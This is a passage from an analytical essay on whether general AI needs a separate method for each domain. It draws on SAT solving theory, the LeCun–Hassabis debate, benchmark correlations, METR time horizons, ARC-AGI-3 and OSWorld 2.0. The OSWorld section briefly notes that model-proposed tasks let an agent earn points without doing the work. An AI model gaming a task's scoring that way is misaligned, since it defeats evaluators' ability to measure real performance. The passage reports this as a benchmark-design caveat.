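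Small backdoors would explain fast solving in theory, but according to their review, industrial formulas often have large ones, and backdoor size correlates only weakly with running time. Another possible explanation is community structure, in which variables form clusters with few links between them. Industrial formulas have much more of it than random ones. But Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) that formulas with good community structure are still NP-hard to solve in general.

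Li and colleagues looked for clusters nested within larger clusters in 10,869 formulas from solver competitions and their own generators. A model based on these nested clusters explained 83 per cent of the variation in running time. This does not prove that the clusters make solving easy, and Li and colleagues noted that no measure had yet combined a strong correlation with a theoretical guarantee across most industrial formulas.

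*Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how solving time grows as real problems get larger. Each formula encodes whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state in K steps, with K running up to 100, and the formulas for each circuit form a family. Solving time grew linearly in 333 of the 766 families, polynomially in 268 and exponentially in 148, with 17 unclassified. These labels come from fitted curves, so they describe only the sizes tested. The ratio of conditions to variables and the strength of community structure were similar in the linear and exponential families. For one circuit, solving time grew linearly for even values of K and exponentially for odd ones.

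The measure that did separate the two groups is the "proofdoor", which Singh and colleagues had introduced. It applies to formulas without a solution. The solver works through such a formula piece by piece and keeps only a summary of what matters for the rest, much as the driver's navigation software keeps only the shortest route to each junction. Singh and colleagues proved that a proof that no solution exists then needs at most on the order of

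n · 3ʷ⁺ˢ · k · c

steps. Here n is the number of variables, k the number of pieces, and c the largest number of conditions in a summary. The number w measures how tangled each piece is, and s is how many conditions from the previous summary each new one depends on. If w and s grow no faster than log n, and k and c no faster than n, the proof has polynomial length.

In the linear families that Zhang and colleagues could analyse, the summaries usually stayed small and the solver derived their content step by step. In most of the exponential families, the computed summaries grew exponentially or the solver did not derive them in order. This is promising, but many of the calculations timed out, and the theorem assumes an idealised solver that makes the right guesses. All the data come from a single application.

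When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the linear formulas, which doesn't change the underlying problem, average solving time rose by 738 per cent. The solver had evidently benefited from the order in which the engineers' software wrote the conditions. Some of the structure that makes a domain easy may therefore come from how people represent it.

There may never be a complete explanation. Singh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every computable family of formulas without solutions, whether the formulas have short proofs in resolution, the proof system behind these solvers. Their proof turns any computer program into a family of formulas that are trivial until the program halts and need exponentially long proofs afterwards. An algorithm that classified every such family would solve the halting problem.

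### Different structures, one method

Mull and colleagues note that some kinds of industrial formula are easy for known reasons that do not apply to the others. Step 3 predicts this, and the difficulty of problems that mix Horn and two-person conditions is a proven example. But the same solver handles several kinds of formula, and its programmers did not need to know in advance what structure it would find in each. Theory therefore supports the claim that structure varies, but not the inference in step 5 that every new structure requires a new method.

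The solver only works on problems that someone has expressed as formulas, and that work can still be specific to a domain. An engineer who has encoded a circuit can use the same solver on a contract, but still has to encode the contract from scratch.

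## Is general intelligence one method or a collection of specialised ones?

People are the best evidence that one system can handle many domains, because they can work out for themselves how to approach unfamiliar fields. A lawyer, for example, can read a new kind of contract without anyone first translating it into formulas. It is less clear whether people use one method everywhere or a large stock of narrow methods that together cover most of what they need to do.

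The forum post *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* uses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of general intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. It asks whether an optimiser can solve real-world problems efficiently without being an assembly of narrow optimisers. The word "efficient" excludes blind search, and the restriction to real-world problems sets aside the no free lunch theorem. If such an optimiser exists, general intelligence is "compact". Otherwise it is an ensemble, which selects or builds a narrow method for each kind of problem and combines the results.

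Both hypotheses are compatible with step 4, that AGI needs competence in many domains, but they differ on how much an improvement in one domain helps in others. A compact system that became better at predicting the weather would also become better at predicting many other things. Step 3 would then be false in the sense that matters, and step 5 would be unsupported. In an ensemble, progress on the weather may not improve anything else. Step 3 is then roughly true, and step 5 follows if somebody has to build each narrow method separately. The author leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, without much confidence, and expects AI to improve far more slowly if it is right.

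### Evidence for a collection

In the early 1990s the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides used the combinatorial explosion to argue that the human mind contains many specialised mechanisms, which natural selection shaped for particular problems. They reasoned that a mind with no built-in assumptions about food, mates or predators would have to consider every possible response to every situation. They added that an animal can't learn everything it needs from its own experience. For example, it can't tell whether helping a cousin is an evolutionary advantage, because that shows only in the number of descendants over many generations.

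This is a good argument for built-in assumptions, but some of them, such as the assumption that objects persist, help in nearly every domain. The point about cousins is also mostly about what an animal should want, and a machine's designers can give it its goals.

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* also cites evidence from the brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to tell faces apart, though they still recognise objects, while a very rare condition leaves people able to tell faces apart but not to recognise objects. Babies of six months distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The paper takes this narrowing as a strong sign that the brain has no fully general method even for faces.

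But the location of a face-processing region doesn't show how the brain acquired the skill. A general learner that saw human faces every day and never saw a monkey might narrow in this way. The author also mentions that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, which would be odd if evolution had fixed its function.

Skills that people learn transfer less than one might hope. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects evidence for this from several decades of psychology. In a 1980 study by Gick and Holyoak, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and sending the parts along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When the experimenters presented the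 story as part of a memory task without saying it was relevant, only 3 of 15 participants found the solution. When they told participants to use the story, all of them solved the problem in one experiment, and 76 per cent solved it at least partly in another.

Experts have similar trouble. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart patients. Radiologists search images for a living, yet they are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture book. When experimenters arbitrarily changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker players did.

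Kilov concludes that an "archipelago of experts", made up of millions of modules that are each supreme in a small area and have few connections between them, would count as AGI. He is arguing against Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who in 2025 reserved the word intelligence for doing more with less, as physicists do when they apply the inverse square law to both gravity and electric charge. Kilov accepts that such unifications happen, but thinks that most human expertise comes from accumulating familiar cases. He argues that if this is enough to make people intelligent, it should be enough for machines.

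Kilov's evidence concerns skills people have already acquired. A neurologist who misreads a heart trace could have become a cardiologist, with the same brain and much the same way of studying. The experiments therefore support step 3 as a claim about finished skills, but they provide little evidence about whether each skill needs its own method of learning. Kilov also doesn't think that AGI is far off if it requires a collection of specialised skills. He suggests that AI developers may already be moving towards it, one narrow competence at a time. Such a collection would, however, need some way to add skills, because new fields keep appearing and nobody can build a module in advance for a science that doesn't exist yet.

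### Would specialists always win?

Even if a generalist is possible, it may not be worth building. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised this worry in a forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He imagined systems with scores from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and defined a system's power as the product of its three scores. He supposed that the first three systems below take equal effort to build.

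| System | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists joined | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |

Multiplying the scores rewards balance, but the social specialist still comes out ahead. In the last row, Armstrong supposed that joining two specialists whose ways of thinking didn't fit together might produce something weaker than either alone. If they combined without loss, the scores would be 100, 100 and 5, and the power would be 50,000.

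Armstrong made these numbers up to show that the idea is coherent, and he remained convinced that general intelligence is possible. Still, they show how much depends on the effort needed to join specialists. A commenter pointed out that a standard method, the weighted majority algorithm, already combines predictors optimally. Armstrong replied that it combines predictors in the same area, while the hard part is connecting, say, a program that is good with people to one that forecasts the stock market. Someone planning an expedition like Columbus's has to divide their time between seeking money from royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew, and an expert on any one of these can't say how much time the others deserve. The host in the guest-list example had a similar problem, because two kinds of condition that were easy separately became hard together.

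### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it does not. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which is very specialised and only seems general to us. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he made the same point. On the podcast he gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of moves.

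Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he wrote that brains are extremely general, and that such an architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was impressed that people had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

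Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "general". LeCun is right that people can't do everything, and Hassabis did not claim that they can in practice. AGI only has to match people, so it does not matter for AGI that people play chess badly compared with computers.

Hassabis's distinction is sound, but his argument about Turing machines does not support it much. A computer with enough time and memory can run any program, but intelligence requires finding a suitable program in a reasonable time. Legg's proof about predictors also shows that the claim about learning, taken literally, is false.

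LeCun and three co-authors responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), arguing that human generality is an illusion. Even if a brain could compute anything in principle, they write, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people don't notice this because they can't see their own blind spots.

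Goldfeder and colleagues also give reasons to prefer specialists. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, which researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its developers designed and trained it for that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite Bylander's theorem to argue that there is no reason to expect planning in arbitrary environments to be computationally easy. They conclude that different AI systems should fold proteins and fold laundry.

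The arguments about infinitely many tasks and arbitrary environments apply to universal intelligence, whereas people do a long but finite list of jobs, many of which have parts in common. The other arguments are better. A protein specialist will quite plausibly beat a generalist with the same resources at predicting proteins. But a system could lose to a specialist program in every field and still match people in all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues say that an AI need not be general to be extremely useful. That is a reason to care less about AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI is infeasible.

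Their alternative goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is more ambitious. They define it as the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. A system that met this standard could reach AGI by learning. They think researchers might be able to build such a system, though probably from several kinds of model rather than a single architecture.

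The two sides also agree on some practical questions. Fortune (2026) reported in January that LeCun and Hassabis, speaking separately at Davos, had both said that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis also still defines AGI by human abilities. In October, 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, described his view that AGI must have the full range of human cognition and be capable of original thought. He has proposed giving a system only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive Einstein's results of 1905, which very few people could do, though Einstein did.

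### Evidence for a single method

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor g. A single general ability could produce this pattern, but so could a collection of specialised ones. Suppose a mind has 100 independent abilities and each test draws on a random 50. Any two tests then share about 25, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5, yet in a set of ten tests, probably no ability contributes to all ten.

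Armstrong adds that g means only that human abilities are correlated, not that they extend to every domain, and that an AI's abilities need not be correlated at all. The discussion below his post compares g to athletic ability. A person with a bad leg is worse at nearly every sport, though the sports require very different skills.

Human success in fields that evolution never prepared people for is better evidence. A commenter pointed out to Armstrong that people specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution produced any creature with an intelligence made for those fields. This is hard to explain if building a general mind and letting it specialise is a poor strategy.

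Armstrong replied that human societies took a very long time to become so capable, and did so by building on earlier work. That is a fair point about speed, but it doesn't explain how one kind of brain could learn all these subjects once they existed. Another commenter suggested that people can learn a domain only if they can map it onto ways of thinking they already have. For example, a chemist might picture molecules using a sense of space that evolved for finding the way home. If the commenter is right, human learning is very flexible but has limits that people would find hard to see, which is close to what LeCun says.

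Yudkowsky made a more theoretical case for a single learner in reply to a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet had used the no free lunch theorem to argue that intelligence is always specialised. Yudkowsky answered that our universe is highly ordered, so one learner can do well across the problems that arise in it. The compression experiments by Goldblum and colleagues fit his answer.

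Order may not be enough to make general intelligence compact. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* predicts that a more exploitable world will favour a more compact method. A commenter disagreed and imagined two landscapes in which a searcher looks for high ground. In one, random bumps cover a single broad hill. The bumps limit what any searcher can achieve, but the best available method is simple because it only has to find the hill. The other is a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes. A searcher who knows where the spikes are can exploit this landscape extremely well, but has to deal with each spike separately. The commenter suggested that the real world has simple principles that show up differently in different places because of historical accident.

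The history of AI provides more direct evidence. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that search and learning, general methods that make use of growing computing power, have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, DENDRAL and the expert systems are a poor guide to how much work each new domain will take.

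Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson, but they distinguish knowledge of a domain from specialisation in it. As computing power grows, they expect developers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, though the system would still benefit from concentrating on proteins. On this account, step 5 holds only in a much weaker form, because each domain may still need its own training but developers will need specialist knowledge in fewer and fewer of them.

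### One way of learning, many skills

The commenter who described the landscapes also proposed a middle position between the two hypotheses. A mind might apply one unchanging process to every task, or it might have a fixed set of special processes and be nearly helpless outside them. The third possibility is that it needs special processes but can produce new ones when it meets a new kind of task. The commenter thought that people mostly fit this third description, though they share some of the limits of a fixed set. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* had used "ensemble" in this sense all along, its author replied, because there are too many possible problems for a fixed set to be practical.

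A commenter on Armstrong's post raised the same idea, suggesting that the closest thing to general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module". It could generate specialised modules for particular domains but would not be generally intelligent by itself.

LeCun has also explained deep learning this way. In IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, he described it as assembling many modules that all train in the same way, with "a single principle to train everything". This view is consistent with his denial that general intelligence exists, because one learning principle can produce skills that are each quite narrow. Chollet similarly defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires skills, and he called human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

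Some large networks contain specialised groups of parameters and send each input to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues take this design as an admission that breadth requires specialisation. It also illustrates the middle position, because developers usually use one procedure to train both the groups and the mechanism that chooses between them. They don't have to decide in advance which inputs each group will handle.

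Step 5 looks very different if one procedure can produce many skills. Suppose programmers need *h* person-years to build a method for one domain by hand. For *n* domains, they need *nh*. A learning system that takes *L* person-years to develop, and then *c* for the data, training and testing in each domain, needs

L + nc.

If *h* is 10, *c* is 0.1 and *L* is 5,000, the learning system takes less work than building by hand once there are at least 506 domains. For 100,000 domains, building by hand takes a million person-years and the learning system takes 15,000. These figures are invented, but the gap becomes large whenever *c* is much smaller than *h* and there are enough domains. Step 5 remains literally true, since every domain still adds some work.

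Better learning methods also reduce *c* in many domains at once. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* objects that this is not the kind of transfer a compact intelligence would have, because it helps a system learn new domains faster without making its existing skills more accurate. But those skills do become more accurate once developers retrain them with the new method. As the commenter replied, even a fully compact system would need some separate knowledge for each domain, because knowing particular chess positions doesn't help in Go.

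Someone else in that discussion asked why an AI couldn't learn all the domains, given that many copies can work in parallel. If each of Kilov's skills took an hour of training, a million of them would take one machine about 114 years, but 10,000 machines would finish in just over four days. Armstrong's problem of getting specialists to work together would remain.

A shared learning procedure is least useful where *c* stays high. Labelled photographs are easy to get, but a fault in a contract may come to light only in a lawsuit ten years later, and doctors need years to find out whether a drug helps patients. A learner can't improve much until it has such examples and feedback. In these fields, step 5 still largely holds unless skills from other domains carry over.

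## Do today's AI systems advance evenly across domains?

If each domain needs its own method, work on one domain should do little for the others, so AI systems should be strong in the domains their developers worked on and weak elsewhere. If one learning method serves most domains, improving that method should raise scores in most of them at about the same time, even on tasks the developers never prepared for.

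Even and uneven progress could each have another cause. Scores would rise together if developers worked on every domain at once, and a single method would still give uneven results if some domains had less data or slower feedback. The most useful evidence therefore comes from tests unlike anything a system was trained on.

### One factor behind many scores

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has compared how different benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on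 another mathematics test.

Another analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive, so models that scored high on it tended to be better at everything from science questions to programming. The second was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to using a computer and doing office tasks, and negative weights to understanding video and to the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

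A single method would produce this pattern, but Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would give nearly the same numbers. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them and developers work on each separately. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

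Release dates make the two worlds harder to tell apart. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both by 10 points a year. Models released in the same year vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each skill. Across five years of models, the skills have a correlation of about 0.89, although within any one year it is zero. Epoch AI warns that its figures partly reflect this effect. Some of its data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

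Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. The results depend on which models and tests the analysts include. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares such factors with g, the common factor in human test scores. AGI could exist without such correlations between abilities, but they bear on how much separate work is needed to develop the many abilities it requires.

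Among the newest models, differences between domains are real but fairly small. Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models, ranks models separately for different kinds of work. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking in the last week of November, 25 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. For building web pages, Fable 5.2 led Carbon by 53 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Carbon would win about 54 per cent of overall votes between the two, and Fable 5.2 would win about 58 per cent of those on web pages.

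### The same growth from different starting points

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human professional needs, that it completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Its model implies that, for a task of length t and a model with horizon h,

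odds of failure = exp(β · log₂(t/h)),

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Where only overall scores were available, METR assumed that β was about 0.6, so each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour then completes 35 per cent of two-hour tasks and 77 per cent of fifteen-minute tasks. METR also corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and it used a different method for Tesla's self-driving software.

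| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

METR did not find growth that was clearly slower than exponential in any of these domains. The similar growth rates in the first two rows favour a common cause, even though the levels are far apart. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use would reach any given horizon a little under two years after programming. This matches METR's estimate of the lag. Self-driving fits the other prediction better, because the gap keeps widening. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20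 months grows only 2.3-fold.

METR calls the individual results noisy, and it had very few benchmarks from domains with short horizons. Clip length hardly affected whether models answered video questions correctly, so METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon for them. There may be no single scale of difficulty that works for every domain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still describes AI capabilities as "jagged" and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its main tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

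### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a test of transfer. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by experiment. The games assume only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. According to the paper that introduced the test, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent for the model in September.

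Many people instead saw a figure of 99.9 per cent, which comes from a different harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls things such as what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies. With this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

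| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory makes a large difference here. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its own best result on the Standard harness by 34 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The adapter result is a fair measure of what the whole system can do, since people also remember their own reasoning. But it can't show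 how much models have improved since March, because the March score came without those features.

Even the rise to 62.7 per cent is hard to explain if each new kind of problem needs its own research programme. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third set-up, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program for finding routes, then one for the rules of combat, then one for predicting the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. Step 3 calls for domain-specific methods like these, but Astra produced them itself while playing.

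The games are much simpler than most human work, with deterministic rules and fixed goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Some of the games are public, so developers can practise on similar ones, and the scores don't show how much this practice contributed.

### Long office tasks

AI systems do much worse at long tasks on an ordinary computer. The original OSWorld benchmark had 369 mostly short tasks. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the best model in the original 2024 evaluation completed about 12 per cent of them, compared with 72 per cent for people. It also reports that the best systems exceeded 85 per cent by July 2026.

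The research group XLANG Lab then built a harder version, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the AI agent must read a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, respond to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and tasks average about 27 checkpoints each.

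The best system in XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and earned 54.8 per cent of the available points. It therefore earned about 43 per cent of the points, on average, on the tasks it failed to finish. Agents could usually operate the software, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final checks. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes.

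Later systems have done better. The results below come from *Qwen-CUA* (2026) and from a November 2026 list by Steel.dev, a website that tracks such scores.

| System | Tasks completed | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | Its developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | Meta |
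| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The last figure overstates the improvement, because a large part of Fable 5.1's apparent lead comes from the way Anthropic ran the test. Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 39.6 per cent, according to results reproduced by Vellum, an AI software company. That is eight points higher than the model scored in the test by Snorkel AI, which helped to create the benchmark. The two Claude Opus results are easier to compare, since both used maximum effort and a 500-step limit. They suggest a rise from about 21 to 31 per cent, though even this comparison is rough because the organisers have changed some tasks since June.

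These scores show that AI is uneven, but they do not clearly support step 3. The tasks cover seven professional fields, from research to business and finance, and the weaknesses that XLANG Lab describes are not specific to any one field. An agent that stopped losing track of constraints would probably improve at both expense claims and visa applications. The scores are also low partly because the test is new. XLANG Lab built it because systems had nearly mastered the old one, which had looked just as hard two years earlier.

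### Robots and spare parts

Physical work has fewer standard tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz lines with a success rate of 96 per cent. Sorting parts is a single kind of task, and engineers design production lines to be predictable. The result shows that general AI companies are making progress with robots, but not that a robot could manage in an unfamiliar kitchen.

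A specialised model can also beat the general models by a wide margin. Partly (2026), a company that makes AI for car repair, reported that its model Interpreter 3 identified the exact variant of 19 cars in 20, while the best general model identified 4 in 20. The gap was much smaller for finding the right spare part, where Interpreter 3 scored 75 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63 per cent.

These figures come from a press release by the company Partly about its own product, so they are weak evidence. If they are right, they show that car repair depends on knowledge that general models lack. The company trained its model for six years on data about millions of cars, some of it licensed from manufacturers, while the general models had the vehicle's identification number and the open web. A general model with the same data might do just as well, so the comparison does not show that cars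 require a different way of learning.

### Does progress follow cheap checking?

The results may also be uneven because AI improves fastest where computers can easily check answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring program rewards the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. A computer can compare a number with the correct answer, or test a piece of code, almost instantly. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real work, partly because reinforcement learning can easily improve AI performance on tasks that take few resources to run and score.

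Like step 3, this hypothesis predicts uneven progress, but for a different reason. Even if the same learning method suited both mathematics and law, law would still lag because slow feedback on contracts keeps its *c* (the cost of adding a domain to a learning system) high. A faster way to judge contracts would shrink the lag, even without new insight into the structure of contract law.

The benchmark results mostly fit. Mathematics and programming are far ahead, and self-driving has improved slowly. Serious driving errors are rare, so it takes a great deal of driving to find out whether a change has made the software safer. But OSWorld 2.0 shows that easy marking is not enough. Programs check the results of most of its tasks, and judgements by AI models contribute only 11.5 per cent of the total score, but the attempts are expensive. Steel.dev says that running Claude Opus 4.7 through the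 108 tasks once costs about $3,870, or $36 per attempt. At that price, a million practice attempts would cost $36 million, although a company pays less to run its own model.

The tasks are also hard to produce. A small group of trained annotators made about 90 per cent of them, along with their files, software set-up and scoring programs. XLANG Lab tried having a language model propose tasks, but many of the proposals combined unrelated operations or let an agent earn points without doing the work.

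Epoch AI treats it as an open question whether practice on checkable tasks also improves performance where checking is slow or impossible. If a model trained on mathematics and code also improves at legal work, developers don't need a quick way to check answers in every domain. Developers are paying for specialised training environments for individual industries, which they might not do if skills transferred easily. But they might also pay for them because the environments help a little and they can afford them.

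Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and seeing whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. A developer could run a better experiment by taking two copies of a model, giving only one reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and asking lawyers to judge contracts from both without telling them which copy wrote each one.

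If transfer turns out to be weak, Epoch AI writes, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Weak transfer would confirm step 5 but would not necessarily delay AGI. Epoch AI doubts there is any limit in principle to training on everything, and expects capabilities to keep improving broadly as long as developers have the money.

### Mathematics and inherent difficulty

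Mathematics is one of the domains where AI has advanced fastest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of very difficult problems, and describes the test as saturated, meaning that it is now too easy to show which of the best models is better. These problems have known answers, whereas Dean and Naibo's 2024 argument concerns open questions, which are a harder test.

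Dean and Naibo concluded that AI will not make such questions much easier to settle, because they measured the difficulty by how hard it is to decide whether an arbitrary statement follows from accepted axioms. No algorithm can decide this in every case.

The problem stays hard even in very simple parts of mathematics. In the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, an algorithm can decide every statement. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in the 1970s that any such algorithm needs more than

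2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ

steps for some statements of length n, once n is large enough, where c is a fixed positive number. When cn reaches 10, this is already about 10³⁰⁸.

Dean and Naibo attribute three successes of automated methods to brute-force search. In each case, the question was whether something exists that a computer can recognise when it finds it, so a long enough search was bound to succeed if the answer was yes. In the first, a program spent eight days deriving a formula that settled a 1930s question about logic. In the second, a SAT solver investigated whole-number solutions of a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. It showed that one can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no solution is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up over 200 terabytes. The third used a language model, alongside other techniques, to improve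 a bound in combinatorics.

They also acknowledged that their argument would be weaker if the open questions mathematicians choose to study are much easier than arbitrary ones, as they might be, just as 2-SAT is easier than SAT. They wrote that it would be highly relevant if automated methods had already resolved a long-standing open question, but that they knew of no case in which computing technology could reasonably be credited with resolving a high-profile one.

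In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in every network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. A search might find a counterexample, which would be a single network, but checking networks one at a time could never produce a proof, because a proof has to cover infinitely many of them. A correct proof would therefore be a different kind of result from the three that Dean and Naibo examined.

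OpenAI has also said that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems. Both claims come from the company that built the models, so they should count as unconfirmed until mathematicians outside OpenAI have confirmed the proofs. Mathematics makes such checking possible, because experts can translate a proof into a formal language and have a computer verify every step. The work is slow, but Dean and Naibo describe it as mostly routine compared with finding the proof.

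If the proofs hold up, Dean and Naibo's conclusion about how hard it is to settle open questions in practice would be difficult to maintain, because it assumes that the questions people care about resemble the general case. That assumption was already doubtful, for the same reason that the general hardness of the travelling salesman problem is a poor guide to how hard it is to plan delivery rounds. The theorems behind their argument will still be true, and mathematicians will never run out of open questions.

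If true, the claim about Sol would also be a striking example of uneven progress, because the same model scored 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness at games that ordinary people can play.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The domains in these comparisons are far from a fair sample of human work. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks it used mostly do not test the key skills of either. Researchers prefer tasks that they can score easily, and those tasks also suit reinforcement learning. METR adds that researchers may choose domains where they expect progress soon. Both habits make AI progress look faster and more even across domains than it is.

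There is also a bias in the other direction. Epoch AI suspects that a new benchmark attracts more attention if the best models score poorly on it. Researchers who look for tests that the best models do badly on will keep finding weaknesses, however broad the systems become. ARC-AGI-3 and OSWorld 2.0 appeared after models had improved greatly on earlier versions.

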